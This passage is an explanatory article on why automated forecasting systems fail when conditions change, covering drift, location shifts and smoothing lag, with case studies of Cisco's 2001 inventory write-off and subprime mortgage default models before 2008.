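# Automated forecasts after conditions changed: Cisco, mortgage credit, the pandemic, Zillow and AI lending

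## What a forecasting system is and how it fails when conditions change

A forecasting system consists of software that makes predictions from past data and the procedures an organisation uses to act on those predictions. Retailers use such systems to decide how much stock to order, electricity companies to decide how much power to have ready, and lenders to decide who gets a loan and at what rate. Most of these systems do well most of the time because next month usually resembles last month. When conditions change, they do badly, and the damage grows for as long as the organisation keeps ordering, buying or lending based on the old pattern.

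### From data to commitment

Suppose a chain of shops records its sales. Analysts fit a model to those records. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the analysts set so that it reproduces past sales as closely as possible. They then use the model to forecast future sales. Before anyone uses the forecast, a planner may adjust it, for example by adding 10% for a promotion. This adjustment is called an overlay. The last step is the commitment, when the chain signs a purchase order and puts its money at stake before it knows whether customers will turn up.

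People are involved in every one of these steps, even those that look mechanical. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described how forecasters of the American economy used their models. They rarely used data from before 1947, although textbook theory held that more observations always help. They refitted their equations often. When an equation's forecasts had been too high for several periods, they lowered its constant term by the average error. Lucas credited this adjustment with making the Wharton model's actual forecasts more accurate than those from its published equations.

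Judgement also affects the data. Early official estimates of output use statistical rules to fill in figures for firms that have not yet reported, as Jennifer Castle and David Hendry explain in the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* After a sudden change, those rules still reflect the old conditions, so the data can contain errors before a forecasting model uses them.

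Once a forecast is made, a person may approve each order or loan, or software may approve it automatically whenever the forecast passes a threshold. Some organisations add a guardrail, a limit set in advance that prompts a response when it is breached. A company might stop buying, for instance, once unsold stock exceeds ten weeks of sales. Banks use the term model risk for the chance of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. In lending, the margin for error is often small enough to measure in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. A lender that earns 150 basis points over its expected costs loses money once annual losses exceed the forecast by more than 1.5% of the sum lent.

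### What can change

A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, so that past patterns stop holding. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) distinguishes it from a local event, which has a beginning and an end. A snowstorm that keeps customers away from a shop for a week is a local event, while a new bypass that permanently diverts its passing trade is a regime change. The first week's sales records may look the same in both cases, which makes it hard to tell early on whether the change will last.

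A regime change can affect a model, which uses inputs $X$ to predict an outcome $Y$, in two ways. Input drift is a change in the mix of cases the model receives, $P(X)$, while the link between inputs and outcomes, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions from its customers' social and economic circumstances, and whose customer base slowly changes. Students replace pensioners, but each group keeps buying what it always bought. Relationship change, which the technical literature often calls concept drift, is a change in the link itself. A household with the same income and address starts to buy different things, as many did after COVID-19 arrived, an example from *Active learning for data streams* (2023). Policy can also change the link. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points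 out that a revised treatment protocol can alter which outcomes follow from the same patient characteristics.

The distinction matters mostly because an organisation can detect input drift as soon as new cases arrive, before their outcomes are known, but can detect a pure relationship change only from outcomes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) notes that a model can go wrong while the distribution of its inputs stays exactly the same. Real episodes tend to involve both kinds of change. *Drift Happens* (2026) also lists label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, such as a rise in the overall default rate. A lender seeing such a rise could be facing riskier applicants, a worse economy for the same applicants, or both.

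Input drift can also cause errors, because a model may have no data in the range where the new cases fall. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict the heating needs of buildings with glazing of up to 25%, then applied them to buildings with 40%. Two methods built on decision trees predicted 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value for 25% glazing. The observed figure was 25.4. The physics had not changed, but a decision tree repeats its outermost value for any input beyond the last example in its training data.

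### Why a fitted model gives no warning

Many models report a range as well as a number. A 95% prediction interval should contain the outcome 95 times in 100. Its width is calculated from the same past data as the forecast, so it is not an independent check. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the historical data will continue. Standard intervals generally account for only the random error. For one common family of models, nominal 95% intervals may cover just 71% to 87% of outcomes in held-back data. Simulation could account for the parameter estimates and the choice of model, but simulating from old data cannot measure the chance that the process behind it will not continue.

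Lawal and colleagues measured how often forecast intervals contain the actual outcome when conditions change, using twelve methods on seven engineering datasets. On familiar cases, the methods that set their interval widths from errors on held-back data covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always return an interval. The three methods with the smallest forecast errors in those conditions covered only 40% to 55%, because their intervals did not widen as the errors grew. Some other intervals did widen, in one case to twice the entire range of the quantity being forecast, which contains the outcome but is too wide to be useful. The twelfth method could decline to answer, and did so for an average of 85% of the hard cases. Inputs outside the training range reduced coverage more than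 changed operating conditions did, to an average of 46% compared with 81%. Sales and loans may behave differently from turbines and concrete, though the mechanism is not specific to engineering.

One of the seven datasets came from an air-quality sensor in the field. Coverage for one method was at least 93% on held-back hours from the calibration period, but fell to between 69% and 74% from December to March. The shift came with winter, so checking the model on the months before December did not reveal it.

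Intervals do adjust once a break is in the data. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a general-purpose forecasting model that Google released in August 2026 after training it on more than a trillion data points. In one test, the level of the series jumped by ten times the standard deviation of its noise. Every method received a history that included the jump, since no method, including TimesFM-3, can forecast a break that comes after the forecast is made. The classical methods' 80% intervals then covered 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes, because the jump had inflated their estimate of ordinary variation and made the intervals very wide. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83% to 89% and were about half as wide, which is a real improvement in forecasting after a break.

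A backtest, which compares a model's predictions with known outcomes, has the same weakness. If the test period was calm, the backtest favours the model best suited to calm conditions. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained models on road speeds in California. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the average error was about 3 miles per hour overall but about 11 during transitions between free flow and congestion, when one model's 90% intervals contained only 55% of outcomes. During these transitions, traffic either keeps moving at around 65 miles per hour or drops below 20, but the models centred their intervals on speeds in between, which rarely last. The overall average hid these failures because most observations came from free-flowing traffic. The historical data did include many rush hours, whereas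 a backtest on years without a housing slump cannot show how a model performs in one.

Choosing among models by their past scores does not help with hard shifts either. Lawal and colleagues found that improvements from tuning on past data carried over to familiar cases and mild shifts, but their correlation with improvement under hard shifts was 0.04. Testers can deliberately add a break to the data, but only one they have thought of. *SynForecast* (2026) describes software that adds a level shift to an artificial series without changing the underlying random path, so any difference in error comes from the shift.

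### Shifts in the average level

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied which changes damage forecasts most since the 1990s. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), they assume, as any real forecaster must, that the model is wrong in unknown ways, the data contain measurement errors, and the economy sometimes moves abruptly. They conclude that a wrong model is a smaller problem than it sounds, and that the main cause of systematic failure is a location shift, an unexpected change in the average level of the thing being forecast.

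Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show why with a short equation:

$$y_t = \theta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i\,(z_{i,t-1} - \kappa_i) + \varepsilon_t$$

$y_t$ is the quantity to forecast, $\theta_0$ is its long-run average, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Each influence $z_i$ enters as a departure from its own average $\kappa_i$, with strength $\beta_i$. These departures are zero on average, so leaving out an important influence makes forecasts less precise but not too high or too low on average. If $\theta_0$ moves to $\theta_0^*$, forecasts miss by $\theta_0^* - \theta_0$ on average, in the same direction every period, until someone changes the estimate of $\theta_0$. This happens even if the forecaster knew the true equation before the change. If every $\beta_i$ and $\kappa_i$ changes but $\theta_0$ stays the same, the errors get bigger but still average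 zero.

Many standard models make matters worse because they pull forecasts towards a long-run average, and after a location shift they keep pulling towards the old average. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility kept forecasting a return to the pre-2008 growth rate of productivity long after that growth had stopped. Plotted together, its successive forecasts all point upwards from a flat line, like the spines of a hedgehog, as the Economics Observatory article puts it. Re-estimating the trend from very recent data would have cut the typical error from 3.63 to 1.21.

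Castle and colleagues tried such repairs on British GDP. They estimated models on data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast annual growth for fourteen quarters from the start of 2008, one quarter ahead each time. A model that predicted growth from past growth gave forecasts that were too high by 1.13 percentage points on average. Adding its latest error to its next forecast cut this average error to 0.10 points, and the typical error from 1.65 to 0.98. This is close to the habit Lucas had described forty years earlier. The correction, which Castle and colleagues compare to insurance, can also make forecasts worse. For unemployment from 2009 to 2014, when the average did not shift, it raised one model's typical error from 0.90 to 1.10 points.

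### When people change because the rules do

Many things can cause a location shift, including a war, a virus or a competitor. Lucas identified a source of change that an organisation or a government can bring on itself. The equations in an economic model summarise what people and firms decide to do, which depends on what they expect. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore their decisions, which changes the equations that were meant to predict the policy's effect.

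His example of an investment tax credit illustrates the size of the problem. A firm that expects the credit to end next year has a reason to buy its machines now, but earlier estimates had implicitly assumed that firms would regard any credit as permanent. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, he calculated that the effect on firms' desired capital would be about 4.5 times what the permanent-credit assumption implied. He conceded that realistic delays in investment would probably shrink the ratio. More data from the years before the credit would not have revealed the difference.

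Those who cite the argument tend to leave out that he called its conclusion "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, because behaviour mostly adapts slowly and forecasters keep adjusting. Exceptions include a tax surcharge that everyone knows to be temporary. He was criticising the use of models to compare policies over the long run. On that reading, the critique applies little to forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand. It applies a good deal more to a lender that loosens its rules and uses old repayment records to predict what the new borrowers will do, because borrowers and brokers also respond to the rules.

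### Thirty units too many

The arithmetic of a slow response is easiest to see in exponential smoothing, a simple and widely used method:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.2 × (last outcome − old forecast)

Each period the forecast moves a fifth of the way towards the latest actual figure. Suppose a product has sold 100 units a week for a long time, so the forecast is 100. Demand then falls to 70 and stays there.

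| Week after the fall | Demand | Forecast, weight 0.2 | Excess | Forecast, weight 0.5 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 70 | 94.0 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 70 | 89.2 | 19.2 | 77.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 70 | 85.4 | 15.4 | 73.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 70 | 82.3 | 12.3 | 71.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 70 | 79.8 | 9.8 | 70.9 | 0.9 |
| All weeks, eventually | | | 150 | | 60 |

After five updates the forecast is still about 80. The excess shrinks by a fifth each week, so over time it adds up to 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 units, about 101 of them in the first five weeks. A shop that ordered exactly to forecast and never subtracted leftover stock from its orders would eventually have enough unsold stock to cover more than two weeks of sales at the new level. Castle and colleagues nevertheless count smoothing as relatively robust to location shifts. By comparison, a model with a fixed average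 of 100 would over-forecast by 30 units every week indefinitely.

With a weight of 0.5, the total excess falls to 60. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of general-purpose forecasting models, proposes judging methods by time-to-recovery, the number of data points after a break before a model's error returns to its earlier level. If coming within 3 units counts as recovery here, recovery takes eleven updates with the slower weight and four with the weight of 0.5.

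The faster weight makes forecasts less accurate in ordinary weeks. Suppose demand varies randomly around a constant average of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The forecast then varies with a standard deviation of 3.3 under the slow weight and 5.8 under the fast one, and all of that variation is error. One week at 70 lowers a forecast of 100 to 94 under the slow weight and 85 under the fast one. Extreme values are usually noise. The textbook chapter *A simple example* warns against forecasting from the latest observation when it is close to a record high, because lower demand has usually followed such peaks. A planner who treats every dip as a lasting change will raise repeated false alarms, which are monitoring alerts when nothing lasting has changed. Statistical tests can balance false alarms against late detection more carefully, but they cannot eliminate the tradeoff.

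### Outcome delay

The formula needs the last outcome, which the shop in the example has within a week. Outcome delay is the time between a prediction and the event that shows whether it was right. An electricity company that forecasts tomorrow's demand knows its error a day later. A company that buys a house to resell it learns some months later what a buyer will pay for it. A mortgage lender may wait years, because a borrower who will eventually default can make every payment until then. In the meantime, the lender can issue many more loans on the same assumptions.

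Delay affects the total excess more than the choice of weight does. Each extra week before outcomes reach the formula keeps the forecast at 100 for another week and adds 30 units to the excess. A delay of 24 weeks raises the total from 150 to 870, and the faster weight reduces that only to 780. There are earlier signs, such as late payments or houses that sit unsold, but someone has to decide what they imply about the final outcome, and people can be slow to notice a change even when they have the figures.

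Cisco in 2001, the mortgage lenders and rating agencies before 2008, the retailers of 2020, Zillow in 2021 and Upstart from 2022 sold different things and used different models, but the same questions apply to each. What had the organisation automated, and what did its staff still decide? Which changed, the cases or the relationship? What could anyone have seen at the time, given the outcome delay? Who acted, and when?

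## Cisco's inventory write-off, 2000–2001

Cisco Systems makes routers and switches, the devices that direct data around the internet and company networks. In 2000 it was for a time the most valuable company in the world, and its chief executive, John Chambers, held up its ordering and accounting systems as an example of what the internet could do for a business. In the quarter to April 2001, its sales fell 30% from the previous quarter. It wrote off $2.25 billion of surplus stock and purchase commitments, more than the $2.15 billion cost of everything it sold that quarter.

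### How Cisco planned supply

Cisco could not expand its own factories fast enough to meet demand, so it paid other companies to do most of its manufacturing. *E-Business Innovation at Cisco* (Anderson, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2003) describes this system. Customers placed nearly 90% of orders on Cisco's website, and outside manufacturers built and shipped nearly 80% of products without Cisco handling them. From June 1998, a network called Manufacturing Connection Online gave these manufacturers direct access to customer information, product specifications and Cisco's sales projections, and notified them as soon as a customer placed an order. Web ordering had also cut the share of orders with errors from 25% to 1%.

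Executives could look up worldwide sales to the minute, and finance staff could close the company's books within a day, which Cisco called the virtual close. These systems recorded orders and sales that had already happened. But some components had long delivery times, so Cisco had to commit to buying them before customers ordered the finished products. Cisco's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended April 28, 2001* (2001), a report to the American securities regulator, describes the basis for these commitments only as "future sales forecasts".

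Cisco had automated order-taking much more thoroughly than forecasting. The surviving evidence suggests that people supplied much of the forecast, though it doesn't include a percentage. Describing the sales portal it launched in March 2001, Cisco conceded that a lack of standard business processes had kept it from having "a single, accurate source of information", which reduced its confidence in the forecast. The new portal gave salespeople forecasting applications, so at least part of the forecast began with what they expected their customers to buy. Chambers, the chief executive, projected revenue growth of 50% a year and assured investors that Cisco's systems could forecast demand with near-scientific precision, according to Dataquest's *Cisco’s Comeback*. After the downturn, he told financial analysts, "We never built models to anticipate something of this magnitude", according to the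 Los Angeles Times' *Cisco’s Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001).

Cisco's managers also had a financial incentive to forecast high. Anderson and colleagues report that Cisco based compensation on revenue growth, earnings growth and customer satisfaction. Running out of parts would immediately hurt revenue and annoy customers, while surplus parts hurt none of the three measures until Cisco wrote them off.

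### Two orders for one router

If a telephone company needs a router in four weeks and its usual distributor quotes twelve, it can place the same order with a second seller and cancel the slower one. Cisco's customers could buy from distributors, resellers or Cisco's own sales staff, and Cisco stated in its annual report for the year to July 2000 that they could cancel orders without significant penalty.

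In the example below, customers need 100 routers a month throughout. The manufacturer can at first ship only 80, and every customer orders twice. The manufacturer mistakes the orders for demand, so in month 1 it begins buying parts for 200 routers a month. The parts take three months to arrive.

| Month | Routers needed | New orders | Shipped | Open orders at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
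| 2 | 100 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 80 | 360 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0, after customers cancel 360 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

By the end of month 3, customers are short of 60 routers. In month 4 the extra parts arrive and the manufacturer ships 200 routers. These cover that month's need and the shortfall, with 40 left over, so customers cancel their 360 remaining orders all at once. The next month they use the 40 spare routers and order only 60. Parts for another 600 routers are already due in months 5 to 7, when customers will order only 260. The manufacturer is left with parts for 340 routers it has no orders for, although customers' need for routers never changed.

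If the need falls to 70 a month from month 5, customers order 30, 70 and 70 in the last three months and the surplus rises to 430. A manufacturer that had planned for the true demand of 100 would have had a surplus of 90 after the same fall. Suppliers can add to the excess by including their own safety margins. If an assembler adds 10% to an order for 200 and its parts supplier adds another 10%, the parts supplier prepares for 242.

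Cisco's write-off led Mor Armony and Erica Plambeck to study this problem formally in a 2005 paper on duplicate orders. In their model, a manufacturer sells through two distributors. If both are out of stock, a customer orders from both and cancels one order when the other arrives. Customers also give up after a random wait. Armony and Plambeck proved that a manufacturer unaware of the duplicates overestimates both the rate of demand and the rate at which customers cancel.

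A simplified version, in which nobody gives up, shows why. If $\lambda$ customers arrive each month and a fraction $p$ of them order twice, then once deliveries are running normally the manufacturer records

$$\text{orders} = \lambda(1+p), \qquad \text{cancellations} = \lambda p$$

If 100 customers all order twice, the manufacturer gets 200 orders and 100 cancellations a month. Every customer has received a router, but the manufacturer may conclude that it has 200 customers and that half of them lose patience. Subtracting cancellations from orders would give the right number of customers, but customers cancel only when a delivery arrives, so the correction comes after the shortage, when the manufacturer has already bought the parts.

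This is a relationship change, because each order leads to fewer purchases while orders keep arriving as before. Processing orders faster does not help. With the virtual close, Cisco could see within a day what customers had ordered, but it might not learn how many of those orders were real until delivery.

### Swings that grow along the supply chain

Orders can also become more volatile at each step back from the customer even if everyone orders only once. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. In 1997 Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang showed that it arises even when every firm forecasts correctly and acts sensibly. Let demand follow

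$$D_t = d + \rho D_{t-1} + u_t$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how far high demand in one month carries over into the next, and $u_t$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$. After a month of high demand, a firm should expect another. It therefore orders enough to replace what it sold and some more to raise its stock. If supplies arrive immediately, the variance of its orders is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{orders}) = \mathrm{Var}(D) + 2\rho\sigma^2$$

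With $\rho = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 10$, the standard deviation is 14 for demand and about 18 for orders. Longer delivery times widen the gap because the firm must cover more months of higher expected demand.

The smoothing rule in the previous section can show how the swings grow from one firm to the next. Suppose each firm uses a weight of 0.2 and keeps five months of forecast demand in stock or on order. Customer demand, which had been steady at 100 units a month, falls to 80. The first firm lowers its forecast by 4, so it wants 20 fewer units in stock or on order and cuts its order to 60. Its supplier sees a fall of 40, applies the same rule and orders 20. The next supplier back, using the same rule, orders nothing.

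Techdirt's *Cisco's $2 Billion Mistake* blamed the write-off on multiple suppliers who magnified demand at each stage. It suggested that the designers of Cisco's system should have played the beer game, a classroom exercise in which students run the stages of a supply chain and typically turn a small change in demand into large swings. This explanation is incomplete because Cisco's manufacturing partners could see its projections and did not have to infer demand from one another's orders, which should have dampened the effect at that stage. But sharing the projections could not remove the duplicate orders that had already inflated them, and component makers further back in the supply chain may have known less.

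### From record orders to the write-off

In August 2000 Cisco (2000) reported quarterly sales of $5.72 billion, 61% more than a year earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times, danger signs had begun to accumulate around this time. Dot-com companies were failing, including important customers of Cisco's largest customers.

On 25 September Cisco's backlog of confirmed orders due to ship within 120 days was $3.83 billion, up from $922 million a year before. The backlog had quadrupled while sales grew by about two thirds. A shortage of parts could explain this, but so could duplicate orders, and the two cannot be separated in the total. Cisco cautioned in its annual report that the backlog did not necessarily indicate future sales, and disclosed that it had started to build up inventory because components were scarce.

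On 6 November Cisco (2000) reported sales of $6.52 billion, up 66% in a year. New orders that month were more than 70% higher than a year earlier. In December the telephone companies Sprint and WorldCom cut their spending, and some smaller carriers went out of business.

Cisco kept adding to its inventory. The table combines the July figures with those in Cisco's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended January 27, 2001* (2001) and the following quarter's report.

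| | July 2000 | January 2001 | April 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the quarter | $5.72 billion | $6.75 billion | $4.73 billion |
| Inventory | $1.23 billion | $2.53 billion | $1.91 billion, after the write-off |
| Raw materials within inventory | $145 million | $941 million | $947 million |
| Financing for suppliers' inventory | $25 million | $645 million | none |
| Inventory turns per year | 7.8 | 4.6 | 7.9, or 3.9 without the write-off |
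| Average days to collect payment | 37 | 47 | 38 |

Most of the build-up was in components. Raw materials inventory rose more than sixfold in six months, while finished goods rose by 23%. Cisco also financed inventory for some of its suppliers, and it used $765 million of this financing to buy inventory over the nine months to April. Its own inventory in January therefore understated how much Cisco stood to lose.

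Cisco and its investors usually compared sales with those of a year earlier, and by that measure growth still looked good. Sales in the quarter to January were 55% higher than a year before. They were only 3.5% higher than in the previous quarter, after a rise of 14% the quarter before. Annual growth is slow to reflect a change because most of the twelve months may have passed before the change happened. If Cisco's sales had stopped growing in October, sales in the quarter to April would still have been 32% higher than a year earlier.

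But the January report also showed that customers were taking longer to pay, partly because weaker conditions had led to longer payment terms, and that more of them wanted Cisco to finance their purchases. Part of the demand Cisco had been measuring depended on its own lending. By May, according to the Los Angeles Times, it had $800 million in outstanding loans to customers and had set aside $700 million against defaults.

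On 6 February 2001 Chambers lowered his growth projection from 50% to 30%. Even the reduced projection was close to the growth in Cisco's slowest year since its founding, which was 31% in 1998, according to the revenue history that Anderson and colleagues compiled.

In its January report, filed in March, Cisco acknowledged that inventory already exceeded current sales forecasts. It also warned that customers facing long waits "may place the same orders within our various sales channels". The corresponding passage in the annual report six months earlier had mentioned cancellations but not duplicate orders. Cisco described duplicate orders as a risk and did not say that customers were placing them, but someone at the company had identified the mechanism before the write-off.

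On 16 April Cisco (2001) announced that it expected quarterly sales to fall by about 30% and an inventory charge of about $2.5 billion. It was cutting 8,500 jobs, including temporary and contract jobs. On 8 May Cisco (2001) reported quarterly sales of $4.73 billion and a net loss of $2.69 billion. Growth in new orders had fallen from more than 70% in November to minus 30% within several months. The quarter's costs included an inventory charge of $2.249 billion and $1.17 billion for restructuring, mainly redundancies, closed offices and the reduced value of companies Cisco had bought.

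Cisco counted as excess any stock of a product beyond its forecast demand for the next twelve months, so the apparent size of its earlier forecasting errors depended on a new forecast. The write-off also distorted inventory turns, a standard measure of inventory control that compares the annual cost of sales with the stock a company holds. A high number normally means that goods are selling quickly. Cisco added the write-off to its cost of sales and subtracted it from inventory, which produced 7.9 turns for April, slightly better than before the trouble began and within its target of seven to eight. Leaving the charge out of the cost of sales gives 3.9.

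### What happened to the stock

By 28 July 2001, Cisco had sold only $89 million of the stock it had written off, or 4% of the original charge, according to its *Exhibit 13* (2001), part of its next annual report. It had scrapped another $105 million and used $49 million after all. It had also settled purchase commitments for which it had set aside $329 million, saving $129 million.

The settlements, along with smaller gains on stock Cisco had sold or used, allowed the company to reverse $187 million of the charge and reduced the net cost for the year to $2.06 billion. The remaining $1.68 billion of the provision covered stock that Cisco still did not expect to use. Cisco again excluded an excess inventory benefit from its adjusted profit in its results for the quarters to October 2001 and January 2002. In its April forecast, Cisco had somewhat underestimated what the stock and commitments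 were worth.

### A hundred-year flood

Chambers described the drop in orders as greater than a 100-year flood and thought it might be the fastest deceleration any company of Cisco's size had experienced. This defence has some merit, because revenue had grown by at least 31% every year, so a model fitted to Cisco's own sales would have had no slump to learn from. Cisco's recent forecasts had also been too low. Larry Carter, the finance chief, said in the April announcement that demand had consistently exceeded expectations throughout most of 2000. A planner who keeps forecasting too low has good reason to raise the next forecast, but doing so makes the error larger if demand then falls.

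Mike Moone, a former Cisco vice-president, told the Los Angeles Times that the company had expected orders to drop in late 1999 as customers prepared for the Year 2000 computer bug. Instead demand grew, some customers waited months for products, and Cisco overcompensated. Viranjit Madan, an engineer who left in November 2000, said the company stopped having parts arrive just in time and stocked up for demand it could never satisfy.

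But Cisco's rivals had been warning of a slowdown, according to Techdirt's *What Went Wrong At Cisco* (2001), which summarised a Wall Street Journal article. Cisco believed that it was different from them and planned to use the downturn to catch up on its backlog. Techdirt thought this would have been a very smart move if the slowdown had been milder than predicted. On this account, Cisco's managers knew about the slowdown and bet that it would be mild.

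The flood defence also concerns only how likely the fall was, whereas the loss depended on how much Cisco had chosen to buy beforehand. Between July and January, inventory and supplier financing together rose from $1.26 billion to $3.18 billion, while quarterly sales rose by 18%. If they had grown only as fast as sales, they would have reached about $1.48 billion. The difference of $1.7 billion equals three quarters of the later charge. The comparison is rough because the charge also covered commitments for parts that had not yet arrived. Holding fewer parts would also have lost Cisco some sales during the shortage. Still, Cisco could have limited the damage by buying less, without predicting when the slump would come.

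Duplicate orders explain why Cisco thought it needed so many parts, but their share of the total is unknown. Ian Bell, a former middle manager at the company, told the Los Angeles Times that some customers double- and triple-ordered to get products on time, and that "When those orders stopped, they stopped hard". But Bell had left in 1999, before the boom peaked. The growth in the backlog and the warning in the January report are consistent with his account but do not show how many orders were duplicates.

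Duplicate orders also cannot explain the whole fall in sales. Cancelling an unfilled order reduces Cisco's backlog, but reported sales come mostly from delivered equipment. If customers had only been using up spare equipment, sales should have recovered within a few quarters, as they do in the worked example. Instead, sales were $4.3 billion in the quarter to July 2001, $4.4 billion in the next and $4.8 billion in the quarter to January 2002, which Cisco (2002) reported was 29% lower than a year earlier. The backlog was about $2 billion in 2001 and $1.4 billion in September 2002, according to E-Commerce Times. Customers' real need had also fallen, and failed dot-coms were selling barely used Cisco equipment in competition with new products. This is compatible with Armony and Plambeck's conclusion, based on their model, that errors in estimating demand contributed to the write-off and the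 downturn was not the only cause.

Some journalists blamed the failure on character. Techdirt's *Cisco Fractures Its Own Fairy Tale* (2001) summarised a Fortune article in which Chambers was so used to good news that he ignored the bad. Customers and analysts told eWeek that the sales force was arrogant and too used to taking orders. If they were right, this mattered for forecasting as well as selling, because a salesperson who only takes orders will not find out whether a customer has placed the same order elsewhere. All of these judgements came after the failure, though, and the same optimism had served Cisco well for a decade. Experiments on how success encourages people to persist are better evidence about such behaviour than judgements made in hindsight.

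Cisco's managers seem to have paid attention to the drop in demand. Chambers cut the growth projection within about two months of the first big spending cuts by customers, and in March the company told investors that it had too much inventory. The managers were much slower to give up the belief that rapid growth was normal. When Cisco announced the write-off in April, it still expected its part of the industry to grow 30% to 50% a year over the long term.

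In a column from the operations research society INFORMS (2010), Cisco said the write-off had helped prompt a wider overhaul of its supply chain. By 2010 Cisco was using mathematical methods to forecast demand, and it expected to need more statistical analysis to make good decisions about forecasts, capacity and risk.

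## Mortgage default models before the crisis, 1997–2008

A mortgage lender may need years to find out that a forecast was wrong, whereas Cisco found out within months. From the late 1990s, American lenders, investors and regulators relied on equations fitted to past loans to predict which borrowers would stop paying. These predictions were very inaccurate for subprime loans, which went to borrowers with recent credit problems. In one large set of subprime loans to first-time buyers, a third of those from 2006 defaulted within about two years. An equation fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted that under 8% would.

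### Predicting default on one loan

The models used facts that lenders could record and pass on. The FICO score summarizes a borrower's history of debts and payments in one number, usually between 500 and 800, and a higher score means lower risk. It excludes income and savings, and its designers built it to predict repayment trouble over the next two years, although many mortgages run for thirty. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the house's value. Documentation records whether the borrower proved their income and assets or only stated them.

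Analysts usually combined these facts in a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{default}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = a + b_1(\text{score}) + b_2(\text{loan-to-value}) + b_3(\text{interest rate}) + \dots$$

They estimated $a$ and the weights $b$ from past defaults. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted such an equation to 267,511 subprime loans. For borrowers with full documentation, $b_1$ was −0.009, so a score 100 points higher multiplied the odds of default by $e^{-0.9}$, or about 0.41. If a borrower with a score of 600 had a 10% chance of default, one with a score of 700 and the same terms would have a 4.3% chance.

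A regulator or investor estimating losses several years ahead also needed an assumed path for house prices, because the equation did not forecast them. For each future quarter, the analyst updated the value of the house, recalculated the chance that the borrower owed more than it was worth, and used the equation to get a probability of default. Multiplying that probability by the likely loss on a repossessed house gave an expected loss.

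### Why rising prices make borrowers look safe

Suppose a couple buys a house for $200,000 with a $190,000 loan, and two years later loses the income they used to make the payments. Selling a house costs 6% of its price. If we ignore the small part of the loan they have repaid, whether a sale would cover their debt depends on how much prices have changed since they bought the house.

| Change in price | Sale price | After selling costs | After repaying the loan |
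|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | $220,000 | $206,800 | $16,800 left over |
| None | $200,000 | $188,000 | $2,000 short |
| −10% | $180,000 | $169,200 | $20,800 short |

If prices have risen, the couple can sell the house, and the lender records the loan as repaid in full. They can also refinance by taking out a larger loan against the more valuable house, and live on the difference for a while. If prices have fallen, they can do neither, and many couples in their position default. The lender had the same information about them when it made the loan in all three cases.

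After a 10% fall in house prices, a borrower who made no down payment may be unable to repay the loan by selling the house, while one who borrowed much less than the house was worth still can. While prices rise, both loans get repaid, so a model fitted to those years gives the loan-to-value ratio too little weight. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) found that among loans from 2007, those with no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default within two years than otherwise similar loans for less than 60% of the house's value. Among loans from 2016, the difference was less than 1 point.

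Refinancing also distorts loan records. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) points out that a homeowner who refinances twice and then loses the house appears in these records as two successes and one failure. Records that follow the homeowner instead of the loan contain only the failure. The industry mostly used loan records, and until the mid-2000s most subprime loans were refinancings.

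A default forecast can fail because its equation is wrong, for instance because it omits something important. The equation may also be out of date because borrowers or lenders have changed since it was estimated. Even with a sound equation, the forecast can fail if its user assumes a path for house prices that turns out to be too optimistic. These faults need different remedies. Refitting the equation every month, for example, does not correct an overly optimistic assumption about house prices.

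### How selling loans changed the meaning of a score

Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% by 2006, meaning they pooled the loans and sold investors claims on the payments. Rajan and colleagues argue that this increase changed which borrowers got loans, even among those who looked identical on paper.

In a hypothetical example, 100 mortgage applicants have the same credit score. Eighty have a 5% chance of default, and the other 20, whose jobs are insecure, have a 40% chance. A loan officer can identify the 20 by calling applicants' employers and turn them down, so that 5% of the loans default. A lender that keeps its loans saves more from these calls than they cost. An investor who buys the loans can check the score but not what the employers said, and so pays the same price for all 100. A lender that sells its loans therefore has no reason to make the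 calls or refuse anyone, and 12% of the loans default, though the applicants are the same. An equation fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 5%.

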